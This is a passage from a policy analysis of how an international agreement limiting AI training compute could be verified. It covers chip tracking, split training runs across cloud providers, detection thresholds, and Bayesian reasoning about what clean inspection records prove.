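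Tracking chips would at least keep the hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, the verifier would only have to search for the chips missing at the start. Those chips would gradually break down, but they would stay useful longer than chips do today, because a treaty that slowed chip development would also slow obsolescence. Rahman notes that a developer could also combine them with newer hardware in the same run.

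A chip registry is particularly useful against distributed runs because they need more chips. If a large group of registered chips stopped reporting their location, that would also be a warning.

### Private violators and states

Rahman rates six measures by how well they would work against private violators and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are his judgments, not test results. He recommends the last four.

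| Measure | Against private violators | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

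None of the measures rates highly against states. Monitoring internet traffic does poorly against everyone, because most traffic is encrypted and a small site may send no more data than a household connection can carry. Slowing the internet enough to prevent training across such sites would affect the whole population.

Of the four measures Rahman recommends, whistleblower programs have the largest difference between the two ratings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three whistleblowers received $83 million after the investment firm Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds. Rahman reports that the US Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips. He would extend the rewards to people who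 report unauthorized training.

An employee of a private company can report a hidden training run to the country's authorities and ask for protection. If the government itself is hiding the run, the employee has to contact a foreign power. The government may monitor the staff, choose them for their loyalty and threaten their families. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, so that no employee has to risk making contact. Inspectors can only interview employees they know about and whom the state lets them meet.

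Financial investigations have similar limits. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a run the size of Llama 3.1-405B, spread over small sites, would cost about $441 million. A private company could hardly spend that much without its banks and suppliers noticing, but a state can pay through institutions it controls. The hardware for a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost only about $1.6 million, which would not be an unusual purchase even for a private company.

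Short-notice inspections can be used against both kinds of violator if the verifier has a site to inspect and the host lets the inspectors in. Rahman's medium rating of inspections against states seems to assume an agreement that guarantees this access.

### A limit on memory as well as speed

The 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty is based only on chip speed. Rahman would also require registration for clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site within the existing limit can have more than three times that amount. The extra memory lets the site train a larger model, which reduces the losses from distributing training across sites. The new limit would cut the largest model that an unregistered site could train alone from about 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

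Rahman's paper and MIRI's blog post agree that a developer would need about five times as many sites, but they give different cost increases. The paper says a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent more. The blog post says the limit "nearly doubles" the cost of "frontier-scale" models, without specifying their size. Neither explains the difference, but the blog post appeared first and may rely on earlier calculations, or it may refer to larger models. The 50 percent figure is more useful because it applies to a stated amount of computation.

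The effect of the memory limit also varies with the size of the run. Rahman's cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already keep every site within 1,280 gigabytes, because the smaller run's model fits and the larger run's model is divided between sites. The memory limit therefore seems to matter most for runs between these sizes, and would do little to enforce the treaty's own limit of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI overstates the memory limit's effect when it says that it "closes the distributed training loophole".

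Scher and Thiergart think verification should aim to make violations at least a hundred times more expensive or slower, because states may be willing to spend billions of dollars. A 50 percent cost increase falls far short of that, though they accept that weaker measures can be useful in combination. The additional sites may matter more than the additional money. With five times as many sites, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use 170 instead of 34. If each site independently had a 1 percent chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering at least one would rise from 29 to 82 percent.

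Rahman expects the memory limit to place little burden on lawful users. Research workstations fall well below it, as does a standard server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes. Graphics studios mostly use a type of memory that the rule would not count. But the memory limit would affect some users who fall below the speed limit. For example, a small university laboratory might own three servers, each with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip about a third as fast as the H100. At 80 gigabytes per chip, the laboratory would have 1,920 gigabytes and would have to register, although its computers are only about as fast as eight H100s. Under the treaty, registering would also subject the laboratory to monitoring.

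## Runs split among several accounts or providers

A developer that rents its chips can divide a training run among several accounts or cloud companies so that each part stays below a compute threshold. This practice is known as compute structuring. Every data center involved may be large and declared, but it is hard for a verifier to find out that the parts belong to the same run.

The term "structuring" comes from banking. American banks have to report transactions above $10,000 in one day, and Egan and Heim describe how customers responded by spreading their transactions over several accounts or days, which is now itself a crime under US law. Regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led banks to report far more, and customers tried harder to avoid the reports. Compute structuring would likewise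 become worthwhile only once providers had to report large jobs.

The parts of a split training run must exchange parameters or updates to produce a single model, and a verifier can look for this communication. Splitting cash into ten $9,000 deposits is different, because the deposits need no further connection once the customer has made them.

### Parts in sequence and parts in parallel

A developer can run the parts one after another or at the same time. For the 10^26 FLOP run that needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days, the developer might move its checkpoint to a new provider every 20 days. Alternatively, it might rent a tenth of the chips from each of ten providers for all 100 days and train ten copies of the model that synchronize regularly.

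| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 5, for 20 days each | 10, for 100 days each |
| H100s at each provider | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| FLOP at each provider | 2 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Data passing between providers | Four checkpoints | Updates throughout the run |
| Clearest trace | Speed of computation | Repeated traffic |

Seferis and Fist consider splitting a run in sequence, with each provider continuing where the last one stopped, the easiest method for a developer because the training itself hardly changes. A checkpoint for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 5 terabytes, including the optimizer state. Splitting a 100-day run among five providers would take four such transfers, which would not stand out among commercial backups. The run's speed would stand out, so Heim and colleagues want providers to record operations per second as well as total operations.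 Each provider could then see, without help from the others, that its customer was computing fast enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

Splitting a training run in parallel across providers lowers the computing speed at each one, but the copies of the model have to exchange data for months. Providers already meter the traffic entering and leaving their clusters, and some bill for it.

If all the accounts are with one provider, Heim and colleagues expect detection to be fairly straightforward, because that provider can see all the jobs. Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for single customers posing as several, to stop them from evading the terms of service. If the accounts are with different providers, each provider can see only part of the run.

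### Linking the parts

Seferis and Fist propose a method for finding such runs, which rests on five assumptions.

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers know which customer is running which job.
4. Providers report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central body. They can use identifiers in place of names.
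5. Developers want a new model within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months. Seferis and Fist regard a delay of three years or more as "effectively safe", because other developers would have moved ahead by then.

The method examines one customer at a time.

1. List the customer's current and planned jobs, and keep those that the rule for single jobs classifies as training or potentially training.
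2. Consider every period between the start of the first job and the end of the last.
3. Find the jobs that follow one another, add up their operations, and divide by their combined duration to get an average speed.
4. Find the jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and do the same calculation for them.
5. Repeat the calculation for sequences and parallel groups together.
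6. Mark the customer for inspection if any total reaches the legal limit or any speed reaches a separate speed limit.

The first step has to work at every provider. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the whole defense fails if tenants can disguise training as something else.

### A speed limit of about 900 chips

The speed limit is the one from the rule for single jobs, which would stretch a frontier training run to three or four years. Three and a half years contain about 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, so for a run of 10^26 FLOP the limit would be

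10^26 / (1.1 × 10^8) ≈ 9 × 10^17 operations per second

About 900 H100s reach this speed at peak performance. Any group of jobs that totals 10^26 FLOP in less than three and a half years must run faster than this on average, so the limit on total operations catches almost no additional runs. In practice, the method would flag every customer whose job, or group of connected jobs, uses more than about 900 H100s, even for a day.

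This is an ordinary amount of hardware. Six of the GB200 racks that INF Tech rented in Indonesia would exceed it. In May 2026, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $2.65 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis figures reproduced in measuredai's *Neoclouds*. At that price, renting 900 of them for a year would cost about $21 million.

Counting such customers exactly would require the providers' records, but fleet data allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 and that OpenAI, probably among the largest users, had about 1.7 million. If the largest user had that many, the second-largest half as many, the third a third as many, and so on, a pattern that city sizes roughly follow, the 1,900th would have about 900. Together these users would have nearly 14 million,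 which is at least compatible with the estimated total.

Not all of the 1,900 customers would be marked for inspection, because some own their chips and others divide them among small, unconnected jobs that the method would not add together. Revenue provides another check. Specialist AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds, earned $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $36 billion a year at that rate, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). If a customer with 900 chips pays $21 million a year, neoclouds have at most 1,700 such customers, and far fewer if a handful of very large customers provide most of the revenue. A plausible range for all providers is several hundred to perhaps two thousand lawful customers.

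That number would grow. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. If users of all sizes grew at the same rate, three times as many of them would exceed a fixed speed limit a year later. Seferis and Fist also expect regulators to adjust the thresholds as training methods improve, and still more users would exceed a lower threshold.

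A higher speed limit would mean fewer inspections, but a developer could then stay under it by splitting a run into fewer parts. The table uses the same assumed distribution of users. Its last column gives the number of parts needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

| Time to 10^26 FLOP at peak speed | H100s at the limit | Users above the limit | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 900 | 1,900 | 32 |
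| 18 months | 2,100 | 800 | 14 |
| 100 days | 11,700 | 150 | 3 |

The 18-month limit looks like a better choice than the one Seferis and Fist suggest. They calculate with peak chip speed, but chips in a real training run reach only about 40 percent of it. A developer that stayed just below the 18-month limit would therefore need almost four years to finish the run, or almost two if it trained with 8-bit numbers. Both are longer than they think a developer would accept. The 18-month limit would also mark fewer than half as many customers as theirs.

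Several hundred inspections a year might still be acceptable if most consisted of a few questions to a well-known company. The US Commerce Department already expects data centers to know whether customers from certain countries use more than 758 H100s. But the method would not suit the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, because the treaty's lower threshold would reduce the speed limit to about nine H100s.

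### Traffic between the parts

If each part of a run stays below the speed limit, the verifier has to link the parts by the data they exchange. Kryś and colleagues think a provider might do this by monitoring how much data a cluster sends and which internet addresses it contacts, but they point out that low-communication training weakens this signal. INTELLECT-1's servers exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the timing less regular. Kryś and colleagues also consider detection difficult while providers do not share information, and they wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was advancing too slowly to deal with the risk.

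Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a lot of traffic, that the exchanges would follow a recognizable rhythm, and that a training job normally has no reason to send data outside. The second point is weaker now because Decoupled DiLoCo spreads its traffic almost evenly over time. The third is too strong because companies back up checkpoints and lawfully train models across several data centers.

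Whether the remaining traffic is large enough to detect depends on where the verifier sets the limit. Seferis and Fist would multiply the model's size by the expected number of updates and then lower the result by "few orders of magnitude". A model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, trained for 54 days at 6.2 seconds per step, would take about 750,000 steps. At 810 gigabytes per update, that comes to about 610,000 terabytes. Dividing by a thousand gives a limit of 610 terabytes. A site that synchronized every 500 steps and sent 4 bits per parameter would upload only about 300 terabytes, so it would stay under this limit. Dividing by ten thousand gives a limit of 61 terabytes, which the site would exceed.

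The verifier can set a low limit because the method counts only data passing between two jobs that might both be training. But the verifier must know where data ends up to count it this way. The contributors to Covenant-72B exchanged their updates through a commercial storage service, so a provider's logs would have shown the storage company's address, not the other contributors' addresses. The verifier would also have needed the storage company's records.

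*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet service providers could look for suspicious transfers, but says a competent adversary might evade this monitoring. A cloud provider is in a better position to detect such transfers because it knows which job sent the data.

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if training required almost no exchange of data. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately, then combined them with a short period of joint training. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier model. If it did, and if the separate parts could also be small, Seferis and Fist think verifiers might need signed evidence from the chips themselves. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* adds that reinforcement learning requires fewer updates between chips than ordinary training, so a shift toward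 it would make runs easier to split.

### The size of each part

Kryś and colleagues' objection is weaker for the largest runs, because any provider would notice an order for one part of such a run, even if nobody detected the traffic. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To keep every part of a run that size below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer would have to split it into at least six parts, each using about 24,000 H100s for 100 days.

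Heim and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024. They expected each new generation of models to need about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold lay just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share of the next model's training below it. Finding that many providers with enough chips would be hard, especially without being noticed.

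Egan and Heim proposed that providers set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They expected few lawful customers to trigger them, because most would use either far less computing power or far more. With these warnings, a customer that stopped just below the threshold would attract attention.

Ansari cites a much broader objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing infrastructure. This objection is too strong for runs whose parts each need thousands of chips, but it is more persuasive for small runs. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a prohibited run of 10^25 FLOP would need at least eleven parts to keep each below the limit, but each part would use only about 260 H100s for 100 days.

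### Providers in 2026

The first assumption, that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, no longer holds for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Such a run draws about 35 megawatts, an ordinary order for neoclouds, whose contracts often cover tens or hundreds of megawatts. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity, according to Epoch AI, which also lists Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as major neoclouds and counts "at least dozens more". Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle also rent out chips on a large scale, and in 2026 SpaceXAI rented its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

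SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips, up from 124 a year earlier. Many are small. Nine neoclouds were among the 40 largest cloud providers by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years*.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, even as the number of companies grew. But the remaining 29 percent comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, enough for 200 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

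Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told the publication Transformer in 2025 that only around a dozen companies owned data centers that could supply enough computing power for frontier models, even across several locations.

Seferis and Fist say that the exact number of providers doesn't matter much. This is reasonable for reporting, since a central body could handle reports from 50 companies almost as easily as from ten. The number matters more for structuring, where a developer splits a run among providers, because each provider needs to host only one part. A tenth of the run takes 2,900 H100s and 3.5 megawatts, and far more of the 209 companies could probably supply that than could host the whole run. The reporting duty would therefore have to extend well beyond the providers that could host a whole run.

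### What providers would have to share

The method adds up one customer's jobs, so every provider has to recognize that customer by the same identifier. A tax number might serve within one country, and Egan and Heim include it in the information they want providers to collect. But a developer that rents through five companies would have five tax numbers. The identifier would have to lead to the owner behind them, and tracing that owner depends on how good the identity checks are.

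Finding the same customer at several providers would not be suspicious in itself. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A verifier would have to compare the customer's total computing use across providers with what the customer had declared.

Someone also has to receive the providers' reports and add up each customer's computing power. American financial institutions report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, whose 2024 budget provided $229 million and 350 staff. The Commerce Department unit that Egan and Heim propose could probably be much smaller, since it would deal with far fewer companies. The US rule of November 2026 does not add up a customer's computing power across unrelated providers.

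Competition law is another obstacle, because cloud companies that exchanged lists of their largest customers could use them to divide the market or fix prices. Egan and Heim see a precedent in cybersecurity, where American antitrust authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing threat information is unlikely to raise concerns. Egan and Heim want similar guidance for computing power, or a law that protects providers who take part. Heim and Pilz suggest that the government run the information-sharing program, which would reduce the need for competitors to deal with each other directly.

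Cryptography could limit what the companies learn. In private set intersection, two parties compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. Two providers could use it to find the large customers they have in common without revealing the others. They would still need a way to add up the computing those customers used, and the comparison would miss any customer that had registered under different identifiers.

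Privacy law complicates sharing information across borders, even between allies. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would pass on some of the information.

Heim and colleagues, and Egan and Heim, cite the Financial Action Task Force as a model for wider cooperation. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. It publishes lists of countries that fail to apply them, and its members examine business with those countries more closely. A separate network, the Egmont Group, connects 166 national units that exchange financial intelligence.

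Most governments want to stop money laundering, but they may disagree about whether to limit AI at all. Heim and colleagues warn that some governments could attract business by offering looser oversight, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. One remedy would be to sell advanced chips only to countries that take part in the oversight.

This pressure would be weakest against China, which makes its own chips. Suppose a Chinese developer ran part of a training run in Malaysia and the rest at home. Malaysian records might show an ordinary, medium-sized customer. Only Chinese providers could report the rest, and if the Chinese government had approved the run, it could tell them not to.

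## What a clean inspection record proves

Suppose that inspectors have visited every declared data center for a year, providers have filed all their reports, and nobody has found a prohibited training run. The verifier still has to decide how confident to be that the other state is complying. A clean record is evidence of compliance only to the extent that the monitoring would probably have caught a violation, because a missed violation would leave the same clean record.

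### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on this idea. The verifier starts with an estimate of the chance of cheating and lowers it according to how much less often cheaters have clean records than compliant states do. In symbols,

P(V | C) = P(V) × (1 − d) / [P(V) × (1 − d) + (1 − P(V)) × (1 − f)]

Here V is a violation, C is a clean record, and P(V | C) is the chance of a violation given a clean record. The detection rate d is the chance of an alarm when there is a violation, and the false alarm rate f is the chance of an alarm when there is none.

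Suppose 100 of 1,000 states are cheating, so the starting chance that any one state is cheating is 10 percent. Monitoring wrongly raises an alarm about 5 percent of the 900 compliant states, which leaves 855 with clean records. If monitoring catches 60 percent of violations, 40 cheaters also have clean records and make up about 4.5 percent of the 895 total. If it catches only 20 percent, 80 cheaters have clean records, and their share rises to about 8.6 percent.

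The same figures also give the chance that an alarm is real. At a detection rate of 60 percent, there are 60 real alarms and 45 false ones, so 57 percent of alarms are real. At a rate of 20 percent, there are 20 real alarms and still 45 false ones, so 31 percent are real.

| Detection rate | Chance of cheating after a clean record | Chance of cheating after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
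| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |

In the top row, monitoring raises alarms about cheaters no more often than about compliant states, so the record is worthless.

These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often monitoring would catch a hidden training run. Chip smuggling offers a rough comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000, a little under half of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the highest. A treaty's inspectors would have more access than journalists do, but their detection rate could plausibly still be between 20 and 60 percent.

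The result also depends on how likely a government thought cheating was before it saw the record. A government that started at 50 percent would still put the chance at about 30 percent after a clean record from monitoring that catches 60 percent of violations. Two governments can reasonably disagree about how likely cheating is after seeing the same record. For one clean year to lower the estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent, monitoring would have to catch about 91 percent of violations.

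If a continuing violation has an independent 60 percent chance of being discovered each year, a second year of clean inspections lowers the probability that the state is cheating from 4.5 to 1.9 percent, but the second year adds no evidence if the state has found a place where inspectors never look.

### Declared and undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues base part of their framework on a distinction that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses in nuclear inspections. A state's declaration can be correct, meaning everything in it is true, without being complete. Inspecting declared data centers tests whether the declaration is correct.

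Suppose the 10 percent chance of cheating is split evenly between a run in a declared data center and a run at a hidden site. Suppose also that monitoring catches 90 percent of violations at declared sites and none at hidden ones, except when a false alarm happens to coincide with a hidden run. After a clean record, the chance of a violation at a declared site falls from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. The chance of one at a hidden site rises slightly, to 5.2 percent, because the record has made a declared-site violation less likely. Strict monitoring of declared sites also gives a cheater a reason to use hidden ones, so the even split may be too optimistic.

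During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons program, part of it at Tuwaitha, the same complex they had been visiting. In response, the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997, under which states give inspectors more information and access to more places.

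The wording of the IAEA's yearly conclusions reflects this difference in access. For a state that has only a standard safeguards agreement, the agency concludes that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state that has also brought the Additional Protocol into force, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, once it has evaluated the state as a whole and found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The agency still infers compliance from a lack of evidence of violations, but only after a search that had a reasonable chance of finding such evidence. According to Wasil and colleagues, it also uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections.

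An AI verifier could likewise certify that no prohibited run took place in the declared data centers, and withhold any broader statement until it had counted the chips and searched for hidden sites. The search would be harder than in the nuclear case because a finished training run leaves no residue like the enriched uranium particles that inspectors can find by wiping surfaces in a building long after the work has ended.

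### Customer files

The value of a provider's customer files as evidence depends on who controls them. An honest provider's files may well show traces of a violation, but a provider that answers to the state under inspection can make sure they don't.

Clean files can even be slight evidence of cheating. Suppose 5 percent of honest providers' files contain something suspicious, while a complicit provider removes every irregularity. Finding nothing would then raise the chance of cheating from 10 to about 10.5 percent. The increase is tiny, but it means the verifier cannot treat such files as even weak evidence of compliance.

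The verifier won't know whether a provider is complicit. If it thinks that half of all violations would involve a complicit provider, and that the files would expose 60 percent of the rest, the detection rate is 30 percent. Clean files then lower its estimate of the chance of cheating from 10 to 7.6 percent. The same files would be much stronger evidence that no private company is cheating against its own government's wishes, because that government has no reason to help conceal the run.

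### Independent sources

A source's accuracy is how often it catches a violation. Its independence from another source depends, separately, on whether the two miss the same violations. The table pairs a source that catches 60 percent of violations with different second sources. Each source falsely flags 5 percent of compliant states.

| Second source | Violations that both miss | Chance of cheating after a clean record |
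|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4.5% |
| Catches 60%, but fails in the same cases | 40% | 4.5% |
| Catches 20%, independent | 32% | 3.8% |
| Catches 60%, independent | 16% | 1.9% |

A weak source that fails independently of the others is more useful here than a strong one that repeats what the verifier already has. The verifier can judge independence by asking what a cheater would have to do to defeat each source. Billing records, identity checks and the chips' counters all reach the verifier through the provider, so one instruction to the provider could falsify all three. Satellite images and electricity data come from different organizations, but a small site can go unnoticed in both.

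Baker and colleagues count six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three are technical (chip security features, network taps and analog sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). They think any one of these, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If each layer independently caught 60 percent of violations, only 0.4 percent would escape all six.

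But some of the layers share weaknesses. A small, loyal team could defeat all three layers that rely on people. The three technical layers work only on hardware that the verifier has located, unless restrictions built into the chips also work at a hidden site. If the three layers in each group failed together, 16 percent of violations would escape detection. More layers also produce more false alarms. With six independent layers and a 5 percent false alarm rate for each, about a quarter of compliant states would set off at least one alarm.

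### Ambiguous findings

Many findings will fall between a clean record and clear proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues list five responses, in rising order of severity: asking for clarification, investigating the suspicious area more closely, using more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, demanding a precautionary pause, and imposing part of a penalty.

If a classifier flagged a large job in a declared data center as training and the tenant had not explained it, the verifier would first ask for an explanation. Earlier arms control agreements set up permanent commissions of experts for such questions, and Baker and colleagues cite research that found them helpful. If the answer was unsatisfactory, inspectors could repeat a larger random sample of that data center's work. The IAEA does something similar when it takes a new inventory of a nuclear facility, which is slow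 and costly. The expense gives the host a reason to keep good records.

If doubts remained, people could examine the tenant's declarations themselves instead of relying on automated checks. The host's relevant employees would look first, and the verifier's staff might eventually read the code, which would end its confidentiality. Pausing the declared clusters makes sense if the job could finish before the investigation does, but switching off 29,000 H100s costs about $1.8 million a day at the May 2026 rental price of $2.65 per GPU-hour. A pause also offers no protection if the real run is somewhere else.

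A refused inspection is stronger evidence of cheating when compliant hosts rarely refuse. Suppose cheaters refuse half of all requests. If compliant hosts refuse only 5 percent, a refusal raises the chance that a host is cheating from 10 to 53 percent. If they refuse 25 percent, perhaps because many sites also serve the military, the chance rises only to 18 percent. An agreement can therefore make refusals more informative by giving compliant hosts fewer reasons to refuse, for instance by keeping monitored AI chips away from sensitive sites.

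A small unregistered cluster could be an innocent mistake or one site in a distributed run. Forty H100s would exceed the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, but at 40 percent utilization they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP on their own. Their owner would have broken the registration rule, but perhaps out of ignorance. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming chips have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a business with no interest in AI could exceed such a limit.

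How inspectors found the cluster matters as much as its size. If they visited a random 2 percent of candidate sites and found one unregistered cluster, the best single guess is that about 50 exist across all the sites, although there could be far fewer or far more. If a tip led them to the cluster, they can't estimate the total this way. In either case, they would want to know who bought the chips, what else that buyer owned, and where the cluster had been sending data.

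Partial penalties deter states from committing several violations that are each too small or too doubtful to punish fully but add up to a serious one. They will also sometimes punish a compliant state. If an alarm has a 57 percent chance of reflecting a real violation, as in the first example, more than four in ten penalties imposed after a single alarm would fall on compliant states.

### How much verification is enough

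In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither followed from the science. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

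Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a similar choice, which depends on how much a violator would gain from a hidden run and how soon the verifier must find it. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to be reliable, meaning that monitoring would very probably detect a violation, and early, meaning before the violator gained a meaningful advantage. A yearly detection rate may not show whether detection would come early enough. If monitoring has a 60 percent chance of finding a run within a year, and the chance is the same every day, it has a 22 percent chance of finding the run within 100 days. For a run that lasts 740 days, the chance is 84 percent. Daley calls detection after a model is finished "information, not a warning", because developers can copy the model by then.

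#### Several imperfect layers

Wasil and colleagues compare verification to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also recommend combining tools because each is imperfect. They deliberately assume that training across distant sites loses little efficiency, so monitoring has to cover small data centers too. They think rules about computations in data centers can't be verified today but could be after a few years of serious work.

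If six independent layers each have a 60 percent yearly detection rate, the chance of an alarm during a 100-day run is 78 percent. If the layers amount to only two independent sources, the chance is 39 percent. This approach is therefore most convincing for a frontier training run, which leaves several kinds of evidence because it needs thousands of chips and many people. It is less convincing for a run of 10^24 FLOP on 290 chips, because a small team might avoid most of the layers in the same way.

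#### Near-complete chip tracking

Koopmanschap and Barten set a stricter standard, under which every facility above the agreed threshold must be known. In their view, the rest of verification depends on finding hidden capacity, because a verifier that cannot find it sees only what states choose to show. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, a site of that size could perform between 3.4 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the upper figure is more than three times California's threshold.

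Tracking chips can give earlier warning, because a verifier that notices missing chips can start looking for them before anyone trains a model on them. But even a very good count would leave many missing. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a proposed US-China agreement, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 missing. If these were H100s, they could perform 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, twice the estimate for training Grok 4.

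The estimate relies partly on the sales records of companies such as Nvidia, and smuggling makes them misleading. Epoch AI's median figure for smuggled chips is about 4 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents it counted worldwide at the end of 2025. China might declare many of the smuggled chips if it joined an agreement, but a verifier could not check that from sales records alone.

Demanding near-certainty can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley describes a cycle in which more intrusive monitoring makes states fear spying, so they restrict access. The other side, still uncertain, then asks for even more monitoring. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which was possible but difficult. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present every conceivable evasion as proof that verification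 is impossible.

#### Tolerating small violations

Under a less demanding standard, monitoring only has to catch the violations that matter. Daley wants it to detect consequential cheating early enough for others to respond. Ansari thinks verification hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning that a state could interfere with it but would probably leave signs.

How much cheating an agreement can tolerate depends on what it allows everyone else to do. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten discusses, would let declared projects continue under supervision. *Plan A* estimates that a project with a tenth of the computing power would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for another tenfold reduction, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would be about 36 times slower. According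 to a reader's comment on the Astral Codex Ten post, the plan's supplement estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence.

Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, likewise say that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. They also estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that states could declare, but this doesn't show how much a verifier could find if the owners tried to hide it. The argument about pace seems sound if the declared projects keep advancing. It fails under a ban such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, since even an inefficient hidden run could then overtake the declared projects.

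Deterrence follows the same logic. If a state would gain G from a successful violation and lose L if others discovered it in time, cheating pays on average only when

G / L > d / (1 − d)

At a detection rate of 60 percent, a violation is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 1.5 times the loss. At 20 percent, a gain of more than a quarter of the loss is enough. Weak monitoring can therefore deter violations that bring little advantage, but it would not deter a state that expected one hidden run to give it a lasting and decisive lead. Daley accepts that a country expecting such a lead would have no reason to join even an agreement that only required states to declare their large runs in advance.

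All of these calculations use a detection rate that nobody knows. Daley proposes joint trials to measure it before governments fix their negotiating positions. The trials would test what monitoring systems detect, how quickly they detect it, and what secrets they expose. For nuclear tests, the international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on such work before negotiators used its results in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI trials would need much shorter cycles, and suggests that countries begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.
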